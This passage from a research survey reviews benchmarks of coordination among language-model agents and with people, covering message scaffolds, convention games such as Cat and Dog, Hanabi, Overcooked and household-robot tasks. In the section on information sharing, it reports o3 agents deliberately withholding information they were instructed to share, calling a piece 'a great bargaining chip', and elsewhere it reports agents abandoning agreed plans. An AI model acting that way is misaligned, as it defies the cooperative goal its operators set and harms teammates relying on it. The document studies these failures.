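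- With a choice of recipient, the model first decides whether to write at all, and then to whom.
- With a fixed format, code fills in the sender's position, load, goal and next action and adds one fact that the sender has evidence for. The model contributes one short sentence.

The table gives average scores over 100 maps, each played five times. A score of 100 matches the planner that has the full map. The numbers in brackets count the tokens a team sent in messages per game.

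| Scaffold | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen-Plus | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, no messages | 18.6 | 38.7 | 42.6 | 23.9 |
| Memory | 50.1 | 53.4 | 50.7 | 25.8 |
| Memory, random messages | 54.2 (3,581) | 53.2 (4,927) | 53.9 (5,897) | 26.3 (3,081) |
| Memory, choice of recipient | 59.0 (2,527) | 59.8 (3,548) | 59.0 (3,916) | 28.6 (1,984) |
| Memory, choice and fixed format | 60.1 (1,857) | 62.1 (2,167) | 60.7 (2,105) | 30.4 (1,592) |

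Memory accounted for about three quarters of DeepSeek's gain and helped Qwen-Plus and GPT-5-nano more than any other single step. If an agent without memory passes a warehouse with room for sand, it can't use that fact later, when it has found sand and the warehouse is out of sight. Gemini gained little from any step, and the choice of recipient helped it most.

The benefit of messages varied less between models. Messages in their final form added 9 to 10 points to the memory score of each of the three stronger models, and about 5 to Gemini's. Writing to a random teammate produced a smaller gain, and none for Qwen-Plus. The experiment can't show whether the later improvement came from staying silent more often or from picking better recipients, because the models gained control of both at once. The experiment also didn't test messages without memory. The scaffold stores reported facts in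 the agent's map, so without memory much of what teammates report might be lost after a round.

The fixed format added only 1 to 2 points but shortened the messages considerably, cutting the tokens GPT-5-nano sent by almost half. Total token use, which includes everything the models wrote while deciding whether to send a message, to whom and what to say, did not always fall. DeepSeek's total was about 4,060 tokens with random messages, 4,090 with a choice of recipient and 4,060 with the fixed format as well. Only GPT-5-nano's total fell substantially, from 8,670 tokens to 3,590.

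Because agents can write and move in the same round, talking costs no playing time here, unlike in the housework and Crafter games.

### What agents did with a teammate's report

Two logged games show how a report from a teammate can help or mislead. In one, Agent 1 was carrying four units of sand and could see only a warehouse with no room for it. Agent 0, on the other side of the map, could see a warehouse with room for eight units and sent Agent 1 its location. Agent 1 received the message a round later, walked across the map and delivered the sand, which raised the team's score from 8 to 12.

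In the other game, Agent 2 told Agent 3 that a nearby warehouse had room for sand. When Agent 3 got there, its own observation showed that the warehouse had no room. It attributed the contradiction to "a sync lag", trusted Agent 2's report and tried to unload anyway, but the action failed. The scaffold's map gives direct observations priority over older reports, but nothing makes the model follow the same rule when it chooses an action.

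Errors like this one may not be the main reason for low scores. Chu and colleagues inspected 40 games sampled from the worst results and labeled each with the main cause of its low score. They attributed 19 to inefficient play, such as redundant actions, 11 to poor exploration and 8 to trouble with navigation. Better messages might have prevented some of the redundant actions and gaps in exploration, but the labels don't show how many.

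### When agreement matters more than memory

The same benchmark includes a scheduling task, in which message rules mattered much more. Five agents have private calendars and must find a 20-minute slot that suits everyone. DeepSeek's success rate was 22.5% with free discussion, 38% when the scaffold also recorded which slots the team had proposed and rejected, and 63% when the agents followed fixed phases of searching, proposing and voting. For GPT-5-nano, the rates were 1%, 2% and 42%. In one game without the voting phase, four agents said yes to a slot that suited all five. The fifth replied by repeating the time, which the scaffold did not count as a yes, and the team ran out of rounds without a meeting. A fixed format may have helped less in the resource-gathering task because an agent there can deliver sand without its teammates' agreement.

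*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* also found that communication mattered more than memory. Its survival game contains resources that several players must collect at the same moment, and jobs that one player starts and another has to finish within a short time. Removing communication lowered coordination scores more than removing the models' notes or their reasoning did. But the comparison understates the value of memory, because the prompt still contained the last eight observations and actions.

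Frequent interaction does not guarantee coordination either. In the same game, GPT-5.4 made more trades than any other model, 49 per game compared with 29 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 4.2% of the available coordination reward, while Gemini earned 17.5%.

### Plans that one player has to explain

Explaining a recipe with several steps takes a longer message than giving a warehouse location. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham et al., 2025) introduces MineCollab, a set of Minecraft tasks in which teams of two to five cook meals, craft items or construct buildings. The designers can vary how much the players have to tell each other without changing the goal.

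In the crafting tasks, players start with different materials. For a bookshelf, one might have the books and another the planks. Every player can look up the crafting plan in the easier version, but in the harder one some players can't see it and have to get it from a teammate. The cooking tasks have a similar variant, called Hell's Kitchen, in which each player has only some of the recipes and may have to make a dish whose recipe a teammate has.

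Performance fell for every model when players had to communicate such plans. White and colleagues put the drop at "as much as 15%" in one place and "over 15%" in another. They conclude that communication is the main bottleneck, but the comparison measures the whole effect of not having the plan. The player without it has to ask for it, the teammate has to explain it correctly, and the first player has to carry it out from a chat description. Some players in the logs never asked, so starting a request was part of the difficulty, as in Collab-Overcooked. Others received the plan but did not follow it.

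Team size had a larger effect. Success in cooking and crafting fell from as much as 90% with two players to below 30% with five, although no player had more to do in the larger teams. The greater chance that at least one player fails would explain only part of this drop. If each player succeeds independently with probability 0.95, a team of two succeeds about 90% of the time and a team of five about 77%. Larger teams also have to avoid making the same dish twice, using up milk that a teammate needs, or waiting for the same furnace. Talking through these conflicts is slow because each player can hold only one conversation at a time.

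A third variation made the building blueprints more complex by adding rooms or materials. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B scored about 10% lower on the more complex blueprints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score did not drop, but it stayed below 0.4 out of 1. Players often undid finished work. In some games, one player laid a layer of stone and another destroyed it.

All of these models date from 2024. Some of the difficulty may also come from the scaffold. The worked example in the crafting prompt contains a mistake: a player reports having ten oak logs, hears that its partner has ten stones, and offers to hand over the stones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 64% in cooking and 47% in crafting. The faulty example might have contributed to the lower crafting score, though the paper doesn't test this.

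### Information that costs nothing to share

Players in Minecraft have to stop work to explain a recipe. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether models would share information freely when sharing didn't interrupt their work. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds, starting with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each player always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory shows which player holds each piece. Players can send any number of messages, and a player who sends a piece keeps a copy. Every player's prompt includes an instruction to cooperate and maximise the total revenue.

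The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send every piece that others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Players need a round of requests and replies before each submission, so a player can complete two tasks every two rounds, or 20 in a game. Ten players who follow this policy complete 204 tasks on average, slightly more than the expected 200 because pieces spread through the team as the game goes on.

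The models fell well short of this, and it isn't clear from a low score alone whether a team failed to ask or failed to answer. Yadav and colleagues separated these failures by automating one side of the exchange at a time. If a model still completes few tasks when code makes all the requests, it is presumably not answering those requests. When code answers every request truthfully, any remaining shortfall must come from failing to ask or to submit.

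The table gives the percentage of the 204 tasks that were completed. The last two columns show results with an explicit protocol for asking, sending and submitting, and with a $1,000 reward for each piece a player shares. A completed task earns $10,000.

| Model | No help | Requests automated | Replies automated | Explicit protocol | Reward for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
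| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

The contrast between asking and answering is clearest with Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3. Gemini's players answered well when code asked the questions, but were poor at asking questions themselves. The o3 players completed nearly everything when code answered the questions, but very little when they had to answer.

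The private notes that players wrote each round support the view that o3 withheld information on purpose. A search for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first found them in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Although the game has no market, o3 often treated it as one, and one o3 player wrote that a piece would be "a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such notes may justify a decision after the fact rather than explain it.

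Unwillingness to share is a poor explanation for o3-mini's low output. Its players answered 95% of requests when they made the requests themselves and 77% when code made them. Only 0.1% of its notes contained withholding language, in runs that averaged just 27 tasks. Yet automating the requests cut its output by two thirds. The code requests every missing piece, round after round, and the players may have lost track of their own work among so many requests. They submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they held all four pieces, compared with 95% without the automation. The test therefore isolates willingness to share less cleanly than its design suggests.

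The title's claim about capability also calls for caution. Across the eight models, the correlation between general ability and output was 0.16, but with so few models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results show that a capable model can cooperate badly, but not whether more capable models tend to cooperate better or worse.

### Explicit protocols and small rewards

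Spelling out the policy doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 78%. The reward for sharing nearly tripled o3's output. Neither change had much effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because they already shared most of what others asked for.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack skill and rewards help models that lack willingness, but only some of their results fit this. By the automation test, GPT-5-mini was unwilling rather than unable, yet the protocol helped it more than the reward did. The model may not have understood that the instruction to cooperate required sending everything on request. With the reward, the share of requests o3 answered rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%. The reward gave nothing extra for submitting, so it must have changed more than the willingness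 to share.

In another experiment, players could not see each other's revenues, the public notices or their own earlier notes. GPT-4.1-mini's output rose from 12 tasks to 25, and GPT-5-mini's rose by 49%. The researchers suggest that seeing other players' revenues makes some models competitive. However, the change also shortened the prompt and removed old plans, which could have raised output by itself.

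Unlike Hanabi and Overcooked, this game has a board of individual revenues. Players in the other two games share a single score, which falls when one of them hoards information. The reward for sharing has no direct equivalent in those games either, because it gives the sender something of its own. An explicit protocol is easier to transfer to them.

### Agreements that players abandon

To plan together, players must share information, settle on one plan and keep to it. *When Plans Collide*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes failures at each stage. Pairs of models disclose too little about their needs, stick too closely to proposals that one model made before learning the other's needs, and abandon agreed plans when it is time to act. Each model can find the best solution when it works alone. The players draw on shared resources but have private projects,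 so a player may break an agreement because another choice benefits it more. The results therefore apply only partly to games with a shared goal.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) gives figures for a game of the same kind. Two players buy wood, stone and other resources from a common pool. Each has projects that the other can't see, such as one that turns three wood and two stone into 50 points. They exchange up to five messages each, then place their orders at the same time. If they order more of any resource than the pool contains, both get nothing. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

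In the version closest to a shared goal, both players can get their best possible result at once, but they still have to choose compatible orders. Exchanging messages raised their joint reward from 57% to 87% of the best possible and reduced the share of rounds in which they overdrew the pool from 38% to 9%. Joint reward rose even more when the players' interests conflicted, from 18% to 63%.

Who can hear a message also affects cooperation when players' interests conflict. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), where group members can contribute or defect, average cooperation was 59% without communication, 92% with public messages and 70% with private messages only. Gemini cooperated less with private messages (31.5%) than with none (55.5%). The paper attributes this to side deals and promises that nobody could enforce. Players with one shared score have no reason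 to make side deals, but a private message between two of them can still leave a third with an outdated plan.

Pairs in the resource game often settled too early. Proposals such as "you take this much" usually came in the first message, before either player knew what the other needed. In the first round, the partner followed about a fifth of them exactly, and two in five of those led to a result below the best possible. To test whether more information would help, Yao and colleagues showed both players' projects to GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash before they talked. Joint reward rose from 80% to 85% of the best possible, but the share of rounds with the best result did not improve (53% before, 50% after). The players also repeated the same orders more often after a result they could have improved on (47% of the time, up from 23%).

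Players broke agreements in about 14% of rounds, with or without full information. Across all pairs, a language model that labelled the transcripts found an abandoned agreement in 17% of rounds, and in 42% of the rounds where players overdrew the pool. These labels are approximate, since they agreed only moderately with human labels on a sample of 40 rounds.

The transcripts show two ways in which agreements break down. Sometimes a player returns to the order that earns it the most, which can happen only if it has a private interest. Other times, the player who proposed a split works out a new one when placing its order, without referring to its own proposal. A cook with no private interest could make this second mistake by promising to chop the tomato and then choosing the onion.

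## Pairing models that have not planned together

A team of copies can score well by relying on habits that no other partner shares. Biswas and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in their three-salad kitchen, using agents that had learnt the game in pairs by reinforcement learning. An agent completed a salad in every game with its training partner, but in only 19% of games with agents from other training runs. Pairs often failed even when both agents had learnt to make the same salad, so they probably relied on other private conventions.

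### Cat and Dog

In November 2026, Hayler and colleagues studied the problem with small games that remove most other difficulties. In Cat and Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to name the animal from behind a wall. Alice can do one of four things:

- turn on a light on Bob's side, at no cost;
- leave the light off, also at no cost;
- remove the wall, which costs the team 5 points;
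- end the game for 1 point.

Bob then either names an animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess, which earns half a point.

If both players know that "on" means cat and "off" means dog, they score 10 every time. The opposite rule would work just as well. If Bob reads the light as Alice meant it with probability *p*, signalling earns an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points. Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, so signalling is better only when *p* is above 0.75. With a partner who is equally likely to follow either rule, signalling earns 0 points on average.

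Bob, too, should guess only if he is more than 52.5% sure of the animal. Below that, he expects to score more by declining and taking the half point, so he should decline if he has no idea what the light means.

Suppose a share *f* of a population of players follow the more common rule and the rest follow the other. Two players picked at random then agree with probability *f*² + (1 − *f*)², which exceeds 0.75 only when *f* is above about 0.85. Signalling therefore helps on average only if a large majority of developers happen to build players with the same rule.

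### Programs that work only with themselves

Hayler and colleagues tested text players and code players. A text player is a model that reads the situation and picks a move each turn. A code player is a program that a model writes before the game, with instructions for both roles. In the prompts, the researchers told the models that the partner would come from someone else and asked for play that would suit such a partner.

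Five models each wrote six programs for Cat and Dog. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Same program in both roles | Another program by the same model | Programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

All five models had nearly solved the game, judging by the scores in the first column, but none came close to the 5 points available for removing the wall when paired with another model's program. The middle column includes only three pairs of programs per model, but that is enough to show that some models did not keep to one convention even across their own programs. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were the most consistent, but they scored worst with other models' programs.

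### Two "natural" conventions

The text players' explanations show how such a mismatch arises. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted no inherent reason to prefer either rule. It considered removing the wall but tried for the full 10 points instead, choosing "on" for cat and reasoning that the first action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called "on" for dog "the natural convention", reasoning that a light is an active warning, and did not consider declining to guess.

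Hayler and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the models' weak reasoning about their partners and partly to their not noticing that no convention exists. Results from the game can't distinguish these causes, since either would lead a player to trust an arbitrary signal.

Some models had no usable convention. Each given the same position 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, which gives Bob no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

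A model with a stable idea of what is natural should at least be able to coordinate with a copy of itself. To test this, each model was told that its partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, but it turned the light on every time regardless of the animal, so its copy could only guess. Gemini 3 Pro could coordinate with its copy because it consistently used "on" for cat.

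### Newer models and longer reasoning

More capable models are not reliably better at this game. The table shows how often (in %) three newer models removed the wall, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 13 | 74 |
| Grok 4.5 | 26 | 46 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 | 11 |

Longer reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal but hurt GPT-5 mini, whose average score fell from 3.2 points at low effort to 0.9 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that when GPT-5 mini reasoned longer, it became more likely to assume a shared convention that did not exist. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

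How often a model removes the wall measures its caution rather than its success, because a signal can still work if the partner happens to share the rule. In a later test with five games per pairing, DeepSeek V3.2 as Alice averaged 7 points with a copy of itself but −1 with both GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro as Alice scored exactly 5 with every partner, which is the score for removing the wall.

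### Shared principles for nine games

Hayler and colleagues then gave the players a short set of written principles. Players were to reject any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The suggested checks were whether a different signal would serve equally well and whether the two players could swap roles. Developers would have to agree on the principles beforehand, but not on a plan for any particular game.

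The table gives failure rates (%) for text players without and with the principles. Each model played with a copy of itself, so the rates don't measure how well the two models would play together. A failure is a score at or below a fixed threshold, such as zero in Cat and Dog.

| Game | What the players must do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal or reveal, once | 53 → 0 | 9 → 0 |
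| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Signal or reveal, over ten rounds | 4 → 0 | 16 → 0 |
| The same with permuted signals | Signal through buttons with unknown effects | 8 → 4 | 14 → 2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | Use a move to reveal a card; one best plan | 23 → 5 | 10 → 18 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same with two equally good plans | 21 → 3 | 20 → 13 |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that can't hold both for long | 14 → 30 | 10 → 10 |
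| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends through a one-person gap | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Matrix Game | Choose a matching row and column | 34 → 3 | 22 → 16 |
| Permuted Levers | Choose the same lever, over ten rounds | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

The researchers consider the first failure rates high in seven of the nine games, since the games are simple enough that a reliable player should almost never fail. The low failure rates for Permuted Levers are partly due to the threshold, because a pair fails only if its two models never choose the same lever. On average, the pairs matched in only six or seven of the ten rounds.

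The principles worked best in Cat and Dog, where every player now removed the wall. Four models from different companies did the same, and all 16 pairings scored exactly 5, up from an average of 3.3. Showing the models examples of good play from three other games gave an average of 4.3, with failures in some pairings.

In Ad-Hoc Conventions, however, the principles made the players too cautious. Grok 4.1 Fast's average fell from 96 points to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 83 to 50, because they revealed the answer in all ten rounds, earning 5 points per round. Trying a convention is worthwhile in this game because the players can learn from the first round. If Bob declines to guess once and then sees what the signal meant, the team can earn 0.5 + 9 × 10 = 90.5 points. Even a wrong guess followed by nine right ones earns 80. But only one player should switch rules after a misunderstanding, because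 if both switch, their rules may still conflict.

In Brittle Bridge, the bridge collapses if both players stay on it for more than one turn in a row, with a penalty of 1,000 points. With the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast's players failed more often because each waited for the other to go first. Their average score still rose from −150 to −16, since the penalty for waiting is only one point per turn.

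The researchers also had a language model revise the principles, keeping versions that helped independently written programs work together. The result is a single sentence favouring actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. It raised Grok 4.1 Fast's scores as a text player more than the hand-written version did, although the revision process had used only programs and two of the games.

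### When the wording helps

The two conventions in Cat and Dog have equal payoffs, but players can use names to choose between them. Tiny Hanabi Fixed has the same structure, with a safe move worth 8 points and two signalling plans worth 10. Programs by different models averaged 9.5 because nearly all of them paired move A with card 1 and move C with card 2. Methods that ignore names would use the safe move and score 8. The hand-written principles forbid pairing moves with cards in this way, and with them the programs averaged only 7.1.

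Text players also used meaning well in Hint-Guess, a game in which one player has to point out a card in the partner's hand by showing a card of their own. Suppose Bob holds a red circle and a blue square, and Alice wants him to choose the square. She holds a red circle and a green triangle. Showing the circle would point to Bob's circle, so she shows the triangle, and Bob can infer that she means the square. In tests that paired four models with one another, the models gave the hint that people would give in 100% of games with simpler card combinations and 94% of games with the hardest.

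Code players did poorly at Hint-Guess because they fell back on fragile rules such as alphabetical order. In Cat and Dog, some programs listed "cat" and "on" first and paired them, while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "off". Translation can also reverse alphabetical order, because the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

The option that stands out by its name or label may also not be the one that pays most. In one game, players had to choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more (1.01), and another had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Either choice is reasonable, but players fail if they choose differently. Original Tiny Hanabi has a similar conflict, because its one best plan pairs A with card 2, while the names suggest pairing A with card 1. Programs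 written by different models averaged 6.5 in this version, well below their score in the version with two equally good plans.

### A hint with two readings

The same problem occurs in the small version of Hanabi, a richer game with three colours, three ranks and a single life. A team that loses the life scores zero. In the game that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 lost, the yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, now useless, that an earlier hint had marked as a 1, and it had just drawn a playable red 1. Gemini pointed out all the 1s in GPT-5.2's hand, expecting GPT-5.2 to infer that the new card was the useful one.

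GPT-5.2 assumed that a good partner would never point out a useless card. Many human players follow this convention, which implied that both cards were playable. GPT-5.2 chose the older one, the yellow 1, and the game ended. A hint of "red" would have marked only the new card, but GPT-5.2 would have had to infer its rank. Hayler and colleagues found that most failures in this game came from mismatched assumptions of this kind. Neither set of principles raised the text players' scores.

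### Players who can talk

Players who can exchange messages could agree on a convention before relying on it. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. Two players each receive a copy of the same 6 by 6 maze. About half of the cells are hidden in each copy, but together the copies show the full maze. The players can write whatever they like for up to 50 turns, but they must agree on every move. GPT-4.1 then extracts the agreed route.

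The score is (*a* − *b*) / *a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance left to the goal at the last valid position. A pair that ends two steps from the goal in a maze whose shortest route is eight steps scores 0.75.

Nearly all of the 32 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, even when the lone model had to combine the two half-maps itself. The drop was especially large for many small models trained to imitate larger ones.

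In one game, two copies of Grok-3 exchanged coordinates such as (1, 2) without specifying the order, and one put the row first while the other put the column first. The first exchange did not reveal the mismatch because the start was at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5), which read the same in either order. The copies had enough opportunity to communicate, but neither identified the ambiguity.

### Which model should lead

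When one model is stronger, it matters a great deal which one writes the opening message. Two copies of o3 averaged 0.88 and two of GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39. Mixed pairs averaged 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did.

In Davidson and colleagues' published examples, o3 opened by stating where its coordinates started, listing every cell it could see and asking for the missing ones. GPT-4.1-mini opened by suggesting a move to the right. When o3 answered a message like that, it partly copied the weaker model's style and discussed the next step instead of the whole map.

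A second experiment supports the explanation more directly. The researchers let o3 write only the opening message, then replaced it with another copy of GPT-4.1-mini. Scores rose substantially, even though o3 had seen only half of the maze and so could not have revealed the solution. Bringing o3 into a conversation between two weak players helped less, and the benefit shrank the longer they had already talked.

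A stronger partner does not always improve a model's score. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored about the same with GPT-4.1 as with a copy of itself, but much better with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A partner that questions mistakes seems to help. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and proposed turning back. Grok-3-mini pointed out that this contradicted Gemini's earlier report, and Gemini corrected itself.

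### New partners in Overcooked and full Hanabi

The results for Overcooked are more favourable. In *LLM-Coordination*, GPT-4-turbo played with a model that imitates recorded human games. The table compares GPT-4-turbo with an agent that learnt by playing with such an imitator. Scores with the imitator are averages over the two starting positions.

| Kitchen | GPT-4-turbo with its copy | GPT-4-turbo with the imitator | Trained agent with the imitator |
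|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 173 | 160 | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 260 | 190 | 126 |
| Coordination Ring | 140 | 150 | 128 |
| Forced Coordination | 180 | 100 | 68 |
| Counter Circuit | 160 | 120 | 64 |

Without any practice, GPT-4-turbo matched or beat this trained agent in every kitchen. In Asymmetric Advantages, however, it did not beat the agent from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, which was designed for unfamiliar partners and averaged 259.

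GPT-4-turbo also scored lower with the imitator than with a copy of itself in four of the five kitchens, and 21% lower overall. Some of this loss probably comes from having a weaker partner rather than from misunderstandings, since two imitators paired with each other averaged only 75 points. GPT-4-turbo played only one game from each starting position, so a difference of one soup (20 points) means little.

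In full Hanabi, the same paper compares each player's scores with a copy of itself and with unfamiliar partners. SAD, an agent trained in self-play, averaged 23.7 with its copy but 11.3 and 8.0 with two unfamiliar agents. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.7 with its copy, and 15.0 and 12.0 with the same two agents. Each average comes from three games.

The choice of partners favours GPT-4-turbo here. Both unfamiliar agents had learnt to give hints that make sense at face value, without a private code. GPT-4-turbo's score also had less room to fall, because its self-play score was only slightly more than half of SAD's. Much of that self-play score depended on the scaffold. In a separate set of games, GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.3 with the full scaffold, 10.3 without a step for interpreting the partner's actions, and 4.3 without either that step or a check for fatal mistakes.

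### Partners who follow and partners who can't

Biswas and colleagues tested a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, using ProAgent's scaffold in the salad kitchen. The model succeeded in every game with the partners that were scripted to always make the same salad.

Other partners had learnt to adapt to scripted cooks. They usually waited to see which salad the other player was making and then joined in. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 89% of games with these partners, compared with 82% for the NestRL agent, which had trained with similar partners. The language model could pick any salad and rely on its partner to follow.

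This advantage disappeared in a larger kitchen with six salads. Each adaptive partner could make only two of the six, and GPT-6.1 Sol was not told which. Its success rate fell to 33%, while the NestRL agent reached 77%. The model still succeeded in every game with scripted partners in the larger kitchen, so the kitchen itself was not the obstacle.

The NestRL agent had learnt to probe its partner by picking up one ingredient, holding it and watching how the partner reacted before committing to a salad. GPT-6.1 Sol received a summary of earlier games with the same partner and improved from 16% in the first game to 46% in the fifth. It could evidently learn something about a partner's abilities, but much too slowly to help within a single game.

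### Why the results differ

A language model works well with an unfamiliar partner when the partner's moves show what to do next and a mistake does little harm. In Overcooked, a cook who reaches for the same onion as its partner loses a few of 400 steps and can then do something else. In contrast, Cat and Dog allows only one signal, and a misunderstanding scores 20 points less than success.

The penalty for a mistake may also help explain why mixed teams did fairly well in full Hanabi but poorly in the small version. A full-size team that misplayed a yellow 1 would lose only one of its three lives, and the mixed teams kept their points even after losing all three.

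Hayler and colleagues come closest to testing whether repeated play helps. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points in a single round of Cat and Dog, but 9.6 points per round over the ten rounds of Ad-Hoc Conventions, which has the same payoffs. The signals have different names in the two games, so repetition may not account for the whole gain.

Repetition helps only if a player changes its behaviour in response to what happens. Programs written by different models averaged 25 points over the ten rounds, half of what they could have scored by always revealing the answer. They did poorly because many of them fixed the meaning of the signals in advance. In a harder version of the game, where the buttons had unknown effects, a fixed code was no longer enough and the programs had to learn from earlier rounds. There they averaged 51 points.

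## Playing with people

In most of the Overcooked results so far, the "human" partner was a model that imitated recorded games. With an imitator, the simulator can wait until both players have chosen a move, so an agent can think for ten seconds without a penalty. A live partner keeps moving while the agent thinks and may change strategy after seeing what the agent does.

### People and robots in PARTNR

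Chang and colleagues had 129 non-experts do household tasks from PARTNR in a web browser, using a keyboard and mouse. They worked alone, with a second person who steered the robot, or with a robot that a language model controlled. The model was either Llama 3.1 70B or Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on successful runs by the larger model.

The study used two sets of 1,000 tasks, called validation and test. Each cell in the table gives the validation result first.

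| Team | Success (%) | Steps | Subtasks done by the robot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93 / 89 | 3,047 / 3,938 | – |
| Two people | 93 / 85 | 2,370 / 2,668 | 59 / 60 |
| Person and Llama 70B | 91 / 87 | 4,268 / 4,080 | 16 / 12 |
| Person and fine-tuned Llama 8B | 92 / 87 | 3,443 / 3,403 | 26 / 26 |

On the validation tasks, people working with a second person needed 22% fewer steps than people working alone, while people working with the better of the two models needed 13% more. The paper's main finding, that a model makes a person slower, comes from these tasks. The paper's text reports the same effect on the test tasks, but its table shows that people with the fine-tuned model needed 14% fewer steps than people alone. Help may have been more useful on the test tasks because people working alone were much slower on them than on the validation tasks.

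The success rates are somewhat inflated because participants could try a task up to three times and were told what had gone wrong. The researchers kept the successful attempt or, if none succeeded, the most complete one. The paper also contrasts people's 93% with 30% for language models, but the 30% comes from two models working together with error-prone vision and movement skills. With exact information about the objects they had seen and reliable skills, the models reached 73%.

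In an experiment by Szlatincsán and colleagues, simulated partners were a poor guide to how much of the work the robot would do with real people. The robot, controlled by a 70B model, did about 60% of the subtasks when its partner was a human played by a language model, who usually finished last. With real people, the robot did 16% or less using the same 70B model.

### One planner or two

Chang and colleagues also compared one planner for both players with separate planners. These tests involved no people, and Llama 3.1 70B did all the planning. The success rate on the validation tasks was 73 or 74% in every case, as the table shows.

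| Control | Steps, objects hidden at first | Wasted actions (%) | Steps, all objects known |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player alone | 2,519 | 5 | 1,590 |
| One planner for two players | 2,298 | 4 | 1,347 |
| Two separate planners | 3,295 | 21 | 1,916 |

Two players with separate planners were slower than one player alone, even when they knew where every object was, so missing information about objects can't fully explain the slowdown. A single planner controlling both players didn't have to guess what the other player would do, but on the test tasks with hidden objects it succeeded in only 56% of cases, compared with 63% for separate planners and 68% for one player alone.

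In many failures, the models lost track of the task. They skipped steps, did them in the wrong order or undid finished work. With separate planners, they often repeated a step, apparently because they were unsure whether the partner had done it. But problems with order did not depend on having a partner. Success on tasks with a required sequence was 58 to 60% under all three forms of control, compared with 82 to 85% on tasks without constraints.

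The models also recovered poorly from errors. If the robot failed to pick up an object or searched only part of a room, the planner often could not find another way to finish the task. When vision software replaced the simulator's exact record of the house, success fell from 57% to 30%. The software might label a shelf as a table or put a table in the wrong room, and the planner had trouble correcting these mistakes. The researchers credit people's ability to adapt for the high success rates of mixed teams. The people in those teams also did 74 to 88% of the subtasks.

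### When a good choice arrives too late

A slow model can choose a subtask that is no longer needed by the time it answers. Suppose Alice, a person, starts chopping the onion for the soup while Bob's model takes *d* steps to decide that he should chop the tomato. If *d* is less than 4, the soup is ready after 16 + *d* steps. If *d* is 4 or more, Alice finishes the onion at step 4 and starts on the tomato herself, so the soup takes 20 steps, as it would without Bob. If Bob then carries out his plan, he chops a tomato nobody needs. He would do better to choose a task that will still need doing when the model answers, such as fetching a plate.

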